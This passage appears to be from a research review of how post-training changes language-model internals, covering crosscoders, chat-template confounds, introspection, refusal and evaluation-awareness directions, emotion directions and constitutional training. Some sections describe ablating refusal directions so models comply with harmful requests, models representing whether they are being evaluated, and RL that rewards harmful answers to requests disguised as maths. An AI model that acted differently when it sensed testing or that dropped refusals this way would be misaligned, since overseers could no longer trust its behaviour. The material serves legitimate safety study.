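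Chen and colleagues found other artifacts in the same kind of analysis. The average number of active features can't differ between models if the autoencoder always keeps exactly 50 active. An apparent scaling law in the concentration of connections disappeared once they controlled for dictionary size. Rebuilding a map on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as retraining the model with a different seed. When they rebuilt all the maps on one type, an apparent trend in the effect of DPO with more training also disappeared, and they withdrew that conclusion.

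### Crosscoders designed to find more differences

A crosscoder's dictionary has limited space, and a shared feature improves the reconstruction of two models at once. BatchTopK therefore favours shared features and may miss real differences. Two newer designs are meant to correct this, and they affect false positives differently.

A dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. The dedicated-feature design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Some were shared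 concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It's a worse trade for anyone who wants to know what training did. The relative norm difference can't identify the errors, because the design fixes it at 0 or 1 for every reserved feature. The same problem applies to Shportko and colleagues, who used a dedicated-feature crosscoder. Their "RL-specific" label is partly a product of the design, so the label alone doesn't test whether the base model lacks these features.

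Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity in another way when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. Then they added the original direction to one model and the translated direction to the other, and another language model rated how similar the effects were. Features that the new design labelled exclusive were more likely to fail to transfer than those from a standard crosscoder. One Qwen feature controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature controlled claims of American exceptionalism. These differences may well be real, but the two models were trained differently in nearly every respect, so any claim that a particular method produced them is untested.

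The Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where the change in activations is small. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards accurate prediction of the difference between the two models:

delta loss = |(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − sum over non-shared features of f × (C − B)|²

Shared features can't contribute to this prediction, so the crosscoder has to describe the change with dedicated features. Kassem and colleagues tried it on ten models that researchers had given a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. In all ten, it found at least one feature that changed the relevant behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction. Earlier crosscoders found such a feature in only four to six of the models.

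The paper describes this as a false-positive rate of 0%, compared with 40% to 60% for the other methods, but it uses "false positive" to mean that a method found no working feature, which is normally called a miss. However, when Kassem and colleagues examined the top three features for each model, in most cases only the highest-ranked one had a systematic effect.

The better evidence on false positives comes from a test that compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, and none had a causal effect. The claim that the top features drive the trained behaviour still holds, but it is more doubtful that these features are new to the fine-tuned models. The base version of the baking model normally rejects the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F,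 but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. So the base model could already respond to that direction, even if it did not normally use it.

### The chat template

A chat template is the set of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. In Minder and colleagues' study, 40% of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these tokens. Another group trained a crosscoder for the same Gemma models without the template, and only 1.6% of its features were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' L1 version. The other group's crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary, which may explain part of the difference.

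Template features are a real effect of training, since the chat model learned what the template tokens mean and the base model did not. But a researcher looking for changes in values or reasoning could easily mistake template features for those changes. The risk is greater when the two models get different input. Base models usually get plain text, while post-trained models get the same text inside a template, so a simple subtraction mixes the effects of training and formatting.

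Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, separates the two with four matrices of differences in activations. Each has one column per prompt, taken at the prompt's last token:

naive = post-trained model with template − base model with plain text

template-matched = post-trained model with template − base model with template

within-model = post-trained model with template − post-trained model with plain text

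difference-in-differences = template-matched on harmful prompts − average of template-matched on benign prompts

Suppose the post-trained model with the template scores 10 on harmful prompts and 6 on benign ones along some direction. The base model with the template scores 5 on harmful prompts and 4 on benign ones, and in plain text it scores 1 on harmful prompts. A naive comparison on harmful prompts, with the template used only for the post-trained model, gives a difference of 10 − 1 = 9. Using the template for both models reduces the difference to 10 − 5 = 5. The same comparison on benign prompts gives 6 − 4 = 2, so only 5 − 2 = 3 is specific to harmful prompts.

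Nakamura applied the matrices to three pairs of models, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. To measure how many separate directions the change involves, Nakamura used the matrix's effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of its total squared size. Nakamura also checked whether the matrix's main direction matches the post-trained model's own refusal direction (harmful minus benign).

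| Model | Effective rank, naive | Effective rank, matched | Cosine with refusal direction, naive | Cosine, matched | Cosine, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Matching the template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Formatting alone can easily inflate the rank this much. In the within-model matrix, where only the format changes, the effective rank was 40 to 60, higher than in the naive comparison for all three models. The matched comparison therefore supports a weaker claim, that alignment changes activations along fewer directions than the dozens first reported.

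Most of the template-matched difference is a single average shift that also occurs on benign prompts. Part of this shift may come from the base model's reaction to tokens it has never seen, which matching the template introduces. When Nakamura subtracted the average benign shift, the effective rank rose again to between about 40 and 60. The low rank therefore mostly reflects a change that isn't specific to harmful requests, and it doesn't show that safety training changes only a dozen or so directions.

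That shared shift also explains why matching the template did almost nothing for the match with the refusal direction, and why subtracting it raised the cosine from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. But some of this improvement is built into the method. Rearranging the terms gives

average difference-in-differences = (post-trained on harmful − post-trained on benign) − (base on harmful − base on benign)

The first bracket is the refusal direction, and the second is the same contrast in the base model. If the base model's contrast is small, the average will point along the refusal direction almost by definition. The high cosines are therefore good evidence that the subtraction removes the shared shift, but weaker evidence that alignment mainly works along this direction. With that reservation, the claim held for Llama and Gemma, and less clearly for Qwen. None of the four matrices adjusts for capability,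 so the claim is still about the total effect of post-training.

### Testing a published inventory of features

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to explain what preference training does. It compared Gemma 2 9B's standard chat model with a version trained further with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. According to the abstract, SimPO increased safety features by 32.8%, multilingual features by 43.8% and instruction-following features by 151.7%, and reduced features for managing hallucination by 68.5%.

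The two models are fairly well matched. They share a base model and initial post-training, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the SimPO model scored only 20 points higher, or 15 after adjustment for style. Boughorbel and colleagues also used BatchTopK and latent scaling, so the L1 artifacts are not the main concern.

The problem starts with their most direct test, in which they trained a crosscoder on the standard chat model and the SimPO model together and found no features unique to either. They then trained two separate crosscoders, each comparing one of the models with the base model, and found 113 features unique to the standard chat model and 92 unique to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, sorted these features into categories, and the published percentages compare each category's share of the two lists.

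Those shares correspond to very small numbers of features. They fit totals of 112 and 89, slightly below the reported ones, and give these counts:

| Category | Standard chat model | SimPO model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
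| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% increase in safety features comes from a rise from 18 to 19 while the total number of features fell. The smaller total alone would have produced a 25.8% increase. If we treat the features as independent draws, none of the differences in the paper's seven main categories is larger than one standard error. The two lists also come from separately trained dictionaries, which differ somewhat even when they describe the same model. The paper's DPO results have the same weakness, since the 32% increase in features for error handling and quality control is a change from 7 to 9.

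The inventory failed as an account of what SimPO changed, but SimPO may still have changed something inside the model. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts existing features too subtly for the direct comparison to detect, and BatchTopK crosscoders did miss about half of the known changes in Kassem and colleagues' ten models. A Delta-Crosscoder trained on the two chat models, along with a same-model control, would be a fairer test of this explanation.

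## What changes inside a model at each stage of post-training?

A crosscoder trained on a base model and its finished chat version can show that the two differ, but not which part of post-training made the difference. For that, researchers need a model whose developer released the weights after every stage. They repeat one measurement on each release and subtract:

effect of DPO = feature score after DPO − feature score after SFT

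Architecture, size and pretraining stay the same throughout, so they cannot explain the result. The subtraction gives the total effect of a stage, including any effect of making the model more capable. Most of the evidence comes from Olmo, and some from Apertus, a Swiss open model.

### Noticing an injected concept

Some models can report that someone has altered their activations. At first, this ability looked like a product of general capability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested nine Claude models from Anthropic. To get a direction for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to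 its activations while it answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The report had to come first because a model that had already named the concept could infer from the out-of-place word in its own answer that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, did best. They succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and none of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey took this as a sign that introspection improves with overall intelligence, but among the other seven models, success was not strongly related to capability. Lindsey also tested versions with the same base models as the public ones but different post-training, meant to avoid refusals. Some of these gave many false alarms, while others detected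 injections clearly more often than they gave false alarms. The base models did no better than chance. These results suggest that post-training matters, but the Claude models also differ in pretraining, and Lindsey could not separate the two effects.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the test on OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage. They compared the detection rate, the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injection, with the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary trials in which it reports one. The base and SFT models both gave many false alarms, and the SFT model's detection rate was 11.5 points below its false-alarm rate. After DPO, the false-alarm rate fell to about zero and the model detected about one injection in ten, which put its detection rate 9.8 points above its false-alarm rate. It detected and correctly named the concept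 in only 3.5% of trials.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The finished chat version reported one in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The detection rate hardly changed, so the improvement came entirely from eliminating false alarms.

DPO used its own data, so Macar and colleagues also trained new versions of the Olmo SFT checkpoint on the same 5,000 preference pairs using different training methods. They trained one more version from the base model.

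| Training on the 5,000 pairs | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None (released SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

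DPO and SFT used the same preferred answers, but their results were 28 points apart. Capability is unlikely to explain the gap, because one pass over 5,000 examples is too little training to change general ability much. Pairs from any single domain, including mathematics and code, produced a positive score, from 3.8 to 14.9 points, so the gain did not depend on a particular subject. These results are decent evidence that contrasting good answers with bad ones has a direct effect.

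The effect is fragile, though. DPO has a setting, β, that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to −0.3. On the Gemma base model, the best DPO run reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version. Other kinds of training can also improve detection. Macar and colleagues trained a single added vector on examples of correct reports about 400 concepts, and Gemma's detection rate on 100 new concepts rose by about 75 points with no false alarms.

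The claim that preference training makes reports of injected concepts more accurate held up for Olmo. It held up only partly for Gemma, where preference training with DPO reproduced only about an eighth of the finished model's score.

### Better detection or a stricter threshold?

A model's answers to a yes-or-no question depend on both how well it distinguishes the two kinds of trial and how readily it says yes. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, mostly avoided the second factor by having models choose between two sentences. They disturbed a model's activations on one of the sentences and asked which one. The disturbance was either random noise or dropout, which sets random entries to zero, so it had no meaning that could affect the answer.

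Fornasiere and colleagues asked checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to pick out the sentence that had been disturbed. The base model did so more often than chance, and every later checkpoint was right over 95% of the time. But when they showed the finished model a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, it rarely answered yes. They traced this to DPO, which made the model less likely to answer yes when uncertain but didn't reduce its ability to tell disturbed sentences from undisturbed ones.

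DPO may therefore have raised the threshold for a yes without adding any ability to detect injections. A stricter threshold alone can move a model from worse than chance, where the SFT model was, to better than chance if the evidence varies more in injection trials than in ordinary ones. For example, the evidence that something is wrong might average 0 in both kinds of trial, with a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary trials and 2 in injection trials, and the model might answer yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

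| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60% | 69% | −9 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | +14 |

Only the threshold changed, and the result looks much like the change in Olmo from SFT to DPO.

Macar and colleagues found "gate" features in Gemma that push the model towards answering no and become less active after an injection. When they reset the top gates to their normal activity during injection trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The strongest gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training built this mechanism. But a stricter threshold would also appear inside the model as a strong default "no", so the gates fit both explanations.

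Another of their results fits the threshold explanation better. At a lower injection strength, the finished Gemma detected 10.8% of injections, and 63.8% after Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction. False alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The finished model evidently contained much more information about the injections than appeared in its reports.

No one has tested whether preference training creates the ability to detect an injected concept. Detecting random noise is different from detecting a concept, and neither group gave the base Olmo a forced choice about injected concepts.

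### Judging who wrote a text

Another kind of self-knowledge is recognizing one's own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the post-trained Llama 3 8B could tell its own texts from texts by others, while its base model could not. They also found a direction in the model's activations that, when added in the middle layers, made the model claim authorship of any text, including texts by people. Subtracting it made the model deny authorship. The two models share their pretraining, but there were no checkpoints between them, so which stage produced the ability is untested. A base model may also fail at such a question because it is bad at answering questions, so whether the ability arose independently of capability is untested too.

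Laubrock studied a related judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The AI texts came from GPT and Claude models, not from the six open models in the main study. In a pilot, however, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged their own chat messages and labeled at most 7% and 14% of them, respectively, as AI-written.

For the open models, Laubrock used a measure unaffected by a general reluctance to answer "AI". It compares the relative probability of the two answers across all the texts. The resulting sensitivity, d′, is 0 at chance and negative if the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock applied the same measure to negated statements, such as a claim that a city is *not* in a certain country.

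| Judgment | Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a textbook summary | Olmo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Author of a textbook summary | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Truth of a negated statement | Olmo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Truth of a negated statement | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Nearly all the change came at SFT, and it went in opposite directions for the two judgments, which a general rise in capability can't easily explain. The information stayed readable, since probes separated the textbook summaries almost perfectly (median d′ of 3.70, where the maximum is 3.73) and the negated statements perfectly, both before and after SFT. The authorship probes were probably picking up ordinary vocabulary, because a classifier using only word frequencies did about as well.

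To find out what SFT had changed, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another at layer 16 of 32. Replacing the Apertus SFT model's activations for the summary with the base model's made almost no difference. Replacing those for the question and answer cue that followed the summary raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, nearly the base model's score. By the middle of the network, then, the two checkpoints had much the same information about the text, but the SFT model no longer used it in its answer.

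This pattern has exceptions. Olmo 3 Instruct got worse at judging short chat messages at the DPO stage, not at SFT, and Apertus showed no clear change on newspaper articles at any stage. For negated statements in Olmo 2, SFT also changed the representation of the statement. Giving the base model the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement. The claim that post-training changes how models use information they already represent still holds, but the stronger claim that it leaves the representation unchanged holds in fewer cases.

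### Knowledge, truth and confidence

Stored facts seem to change least. Du and colleagues located them using pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran a model on the false statement and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the true one. If a replacement pushed the answer towards "true", they treated that layer and token position as part of where the model stores the fact.

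Repeating this across all layers and positions produces a map. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The map of an SFT version correlated about as strongly with the base model's, but another group trained that version from the same base model, so it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's post-trained model. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before computing the correlations, which makes the maps look somewhat more alike than they are. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

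Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The claim that post-training leaves the locations where facts are stored mostly unchanged still holds. Any gain in capability makes this result more convincing, because it could also have made the maps of those locations differ.

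The effect of post-training on how models represent truth is harder to determine. Du and colleagues found similar truth directions before and after post-training, but the information along a direction can get clearer even if the direction stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model, regardless of how many labelled examples the probes were trained on. But the errors had already been falling throughout pretraining. With a million labels, the error rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 28.6% early in pretraining, 15.1% at the end of the first stage and 11.1% in the released base model. The error rate for the 32-billion-parameter base model was 7.2%.

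Truth becomes easier to read from a model's internals with more pretraining and in larger models, both of which also increase capability. The further improvement in post-training could also come from greater capability. The evidence still supports a total effect of post-training, but a direct effect that bypasses capability is untested.

Post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with base models. Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" explain the difference. These neurons, identified in earlier work, are in the last layer and make a model's predictions more or less certain while hardly affecting which word it ranks highest. If post-training changed confidence through these neurons, the base and post-trained models should have had different ones. They had largely the same ones, so something else must account for most of the difference in confidence.

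### Refusal and evaluation awareness

Post-training changes a model's internal representation of refusal much more than its representation of truth. Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models but did not show when the change in refusal happens. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracks that change across the released Olmo checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a refusal direction, removed it from the activations and counted how many of 60 harmful requests the model still refused.

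The base model rarely refused anything, so removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. All the later checkpoints refused nearly every request before the direction was removed. Removing it from the SFT model reduced refusals, but by much less than in the DPO and reinforcement-learning models. The SFT model's direction was already closely aligned with the final one, so the later stages mostly made refusal depend more heavily on it.

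The claim that post-training gives a model a working refusal direction still holds, but the base model can already act on that direction. Du and colleagues found that a post-trained model's refusal direction also works when they add it to the base model. The base model seems to lack a reliable link from harmful requests to that direction.

Evaluation awareness develops in a similar way. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other to an AI evaluator. Between the base model and the later stages, the direction changed less in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (cosine similarity 0.83) than in the 7-billion-parameter version (0.72). In both, it barely changed after SFT. The base models' directions already separated test questions from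 ordinary conversations. SFT improved the separation, which then stayed about the same.

Pushing activations along the direction made the models more likely to mention that they were being tested, and this effect grew at each stage. Without any intervention, the 32-billion-parameter model showed at least weak signs of evaluation awareness in 0.9% of its answers as a base model, 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after reinforcement learning. The last increase may simply be due to the reasoning model writing out more of its reasoning. In the smaller model, the rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after SFT and then stayed at around 3%.

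Evaluation awareness is therefore only partly a product of post-training. The base models already represent the distinction between evaluation and ordinary use, and post-training sharpens it and increases its influence on what the model writes. The chat template may also account for some of the difference between the directions found in the base models and those found at later stages. Whether post-training has a direct effect on evaluation awareness, separate from capability, has not been tested.

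### The limits of a fixed order

All these studies depend on stages that developers run in one order. Each stage brings new data and a new objective, and capability usually rises along the way. These changes are hard to separate in, for example, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). The researchers gave Olmo 2 7B a list that matched names with tasks, then distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names.

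The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials, the SFT model on 58, the DPO model on 49 and the final model on 48. A probe's accuracy at reading the right task from the activations also changed mostly at SFT, rising from 78.7% to 95.3% and then levelling off. Imitating dialogues may have made this information clearer, but the SFT data may also have contained a lot of practice at looking things up in a prompt, or the model may have become more capable in general. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training objective. Whether SFT improved the representation independently of capability is untested.

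Experiments that vary one factor at a time can help separate the effects of the data from those of the objective. Macar and colleagues kept the data fixed, varied the objective, and found that the objective mattered a great deal. Laubrock kept the objective fixed and varied the data, running SFT on the Olmo 2 7B base model several times with the same 20,000 conversations and changing only a small set of added examples. With no added examples, d′ for the authorship of newspaper articles was −0.06. With 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles, it rose to 2.18. With random labels, it was −0.06 again. So SFT has no fixed effect on this judgment, and a modest amount of data can determine the result.

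The same correctly labelled examples made the model worse at judging short chat messages, where d′ fell to −0.58. The signs of AI writing in news articles were misleading in chats. These results don't identify what caused the decline in the official SFT model, because the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

The fixed order is also a problem because the effect of a stage can depend on what came before it. Macar and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, which showed that introspection doesn't require SFT first. Refusal appears to be more sensitive to a model's earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six versions of one model that received different data at the end of pretraining and then the same post-training. After SFT, they were within a few points of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. After DPO, they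 refused harmful requests at clearly different rates, and the version that had received safety data refused most consistently.

The researchers measured the ratio of variation between versions to variation between random seeds. It rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. With three seeds per version, 3.3 is just above the usual significance threshold, so the versions probably already differed slightly after SFT, but most of the difference became visible only at DPO. Anyone relying on a staged-checkpoint study would attribute all of it to DPO, even though every version had the same DPO recipe and pretraining caused the difference.

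Reusing a probe from an earlier stage can also mislead. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of Olmo 3 7B that skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy at recalling items from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When they retrained the probe at each checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss of information came from using an outdated probe.

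## Does constitutional training leave its own internal mark?

None of the Olmo stages uses a constitution, so they can't show what training on one does. The strongest claim about constitutional training is that the written principles become features inside the model, and that ordinary preference training wouldn't produce those features even if it led to the same behaviour. The behaviour has to be the same because models that behave differently always differ somewhere inside. If a model is trained on a constitution that favours certain cheeses, its activations on questions about cheese will probably change, but training on preference labels that favour the same cheeses would change them too.

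To support the claim, researchers would need two models trained from the same base, one with a constitution and one on ordinary preference labels. The models would have to be about equally capable and behave alike, and only the constitutional one should have the feature. The difference may be small. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Constitutional AI differs from RLHF mainly in having an AI rank the answers. If the AI ranks most pairs as people would, the two models get nearly the same training.

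### Emotion directions in Claude

Anthropic uses a constitution to train Claude, and it has compared a Claude model's activations before and after post-training. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. For each emotion word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word.
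2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The resulting directions affect what the model does. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score in the model's stated preferences by an average of 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, while adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

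Sofroniew and colleagues then measured the same 171 directions in the base model and the post-trained model, just before the assistant's answer. Across emotions, the two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training raised the activations for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate.

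The researchers conclude that the model largely inherited these directions from pretraining, and that post-training changed how strongly they activate. However, they took the directions only from the post-trained model and assumed that each one means the same thing in the base model. The list also contains only ordinary human emotions, which a model would learn from any large collection of text, so a feature specific to the constitution would probably not be on it.

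The evidence for character traits is more direct. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the model after post-training. With this support, the claim that pretraining supplies most of these directions held up. The claim that post-training changed how strongly Claude's emotion directions activate also held up, as a claim about post-training's total effect.

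Whether the constitution caused that change is another matter, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it did. Claude's post-training also included reinforcement learning on tasks such as operating software, and Anthropic has not published the full recipe. The comparison gives only the left-hand side of this sum:

change in activations = effect of the constitution + effect of reinforcement learning on tasks + effect of everything else + interactions

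Any division of the total among the terms on the right fits the data equally well. Adding another developer's model wouldn't help, because its base model and the rest of its training would differ too. Even Claude's base model may have been influenced by the constitution. When asked about being retired, it described itself as an assistant that Anthropic created "to be helpful, harmless, and honest", so it had apparently been trained on text about Claude's intended character before post-training.

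Across emotions, the changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts. This weakly suggests a general change of tone, because principles about handling distress or flattery should affect some situations more than others. But a constitution could also set a general tone, and the claim that the constitution changed Claude's emotion activations is untested.

### Emotion directions in small open models

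*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) looked for representations of 20 emotions in small open models, using two methods. In one, each model wrote its own stories about an emotion. In the other, all the models read the same short passages. Jeong scored the results by the average cosine similarity between emotion directions, where a lower score means the emotions are more distinct.

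| Model | Own stories: base | Own stories: instruction-tuned | Same passages: base | Same passages: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.601 |

With the models' own stories, instruction tuning had a large effect in Llama 3.2 3B, a small one in Llama 3.1 8B and none in Mistral 7B. Size had no consistent effect, and the most distinct emotions (0.357) came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

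The story method also measures capability, because base models can't reliably write a sad story on request. It also gives each model different text, which can create false differences. The shared passages avoid both problems. With them, instruction tuning still made emotions more distinct inside the Llama models, but the improvement fell from 0.192 to 0.072 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.038 to 0.024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The result did not hold for Mistral.

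Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by using one set of directions for both versions of Claude, but as a result they can't tell whether the directions themselves changed. Jeong found that the effect of post-training varied a lot among just three pairs of models, so findings from Claude may not apply to other models.

### Values in models that never saw the constitution

If a model needed constitutional training to represent the trade-offs in a constitution, models trained without it should not represent them. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote a constitution covering ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. They looked for its priorities in five existing instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, none of which had been trained on it.

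They gave the models requests that put two values in conflict, and another model judged which value each answer had protected. For each pair of values, they found a direction in the activations that predicted the judgment. They then gave every value a number, called a loading, on one axis shared by all the pairs:

direction for values A and B = (loading of A − loading of B) × shared axis

For example, this formula gives a direction for honesty against privacy without any labelled conflicts between those two values. Che and Wu tested such directions by measuring how often an answer that broke the stated priority scored higher than one that followed it. The averages for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where chance is 0.5. They scored prompts that put one value first separately from prompts that put the other first, so the instruction alone could not produce this result. In one Qwen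 model, pushing activations along such directions changed the judged trade-offs by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

A model can represent a constitution's trade-offs without training on it. But a single shared axis is a crude representation of ten values. It mostly contrasts helpfulness and autonomy with protective values, and its predictions were weaker when two protective values, such as honesty and wellbeing, conflicted. If constitutional training adds features, a good place to look for them would be in how the model prioritizes protective values against each other.

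Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a theory of why constitutional training might add no features. "RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the version of preference training that Constitutional AI uses. In Young's model, pretraining has already produced directions for human values, but they have little influence on what the model writes. The constitution picks out one of these directions, and training adds it to the direction that determines the model's output:

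new output direction = old output direction + λ × direction picked out by the constitution

The size of λ depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. In Young's example, the safety direction is (1, 0), the old output direction is (0.1, 0.995) and the constitution's direction is (0.95, 0.31). Adding λ times the constitution's direction to the old one, with λ = 1, gives (1.05, 1.305), which raises the cosine similarity with safety from 0.10 to 0.63. Human labels that gave the same direction would produce the same model, so the constitution would leave no internal mark of its own.

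This fits the evidence on refusal, where base models can already act on a direction that they rarely use. But Young assumes that training leaves the representations unchanged, so the theory isn't evidence that constitutional training adds no features.

### Experiments that train on constitutions

Several groups have trained open models on constitutions, and some of their comparisons are well matched. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on four constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. Each copy was trained on 1,000 examples built from the same prompts, with answers that a larger model had revised to fit that copy's constitution.

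Del Pinal and colleagues then asked the models whether they agreed with various ethical statements, and the answers supported the claim that a constitution's content shapes behaviour. The consequentialist constitution made the model more utilitarian and less inclined to follow fixed moral rules, and the Kantian one did the opposite. Results for the subordinate constitution were less clear. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained two models on documents describing different specifications of intended behaviour. After identical alignment training, the models adopted different values depending on which specification their documents had described.

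An effect of constitutional training may still not come from a particular principle in the constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open OpenAI model on constitutions with five rules, including one against causing harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the constitutional models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reinforcement learning. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted the change about as well, so that rule did not cause the slower change, which must have come from the training procedure or the other rules.

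Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also reduced its own misbehaviour, to about zero on one test. These results are about behaviour, and similar behaviour after different training is weak evidence of similar internals.

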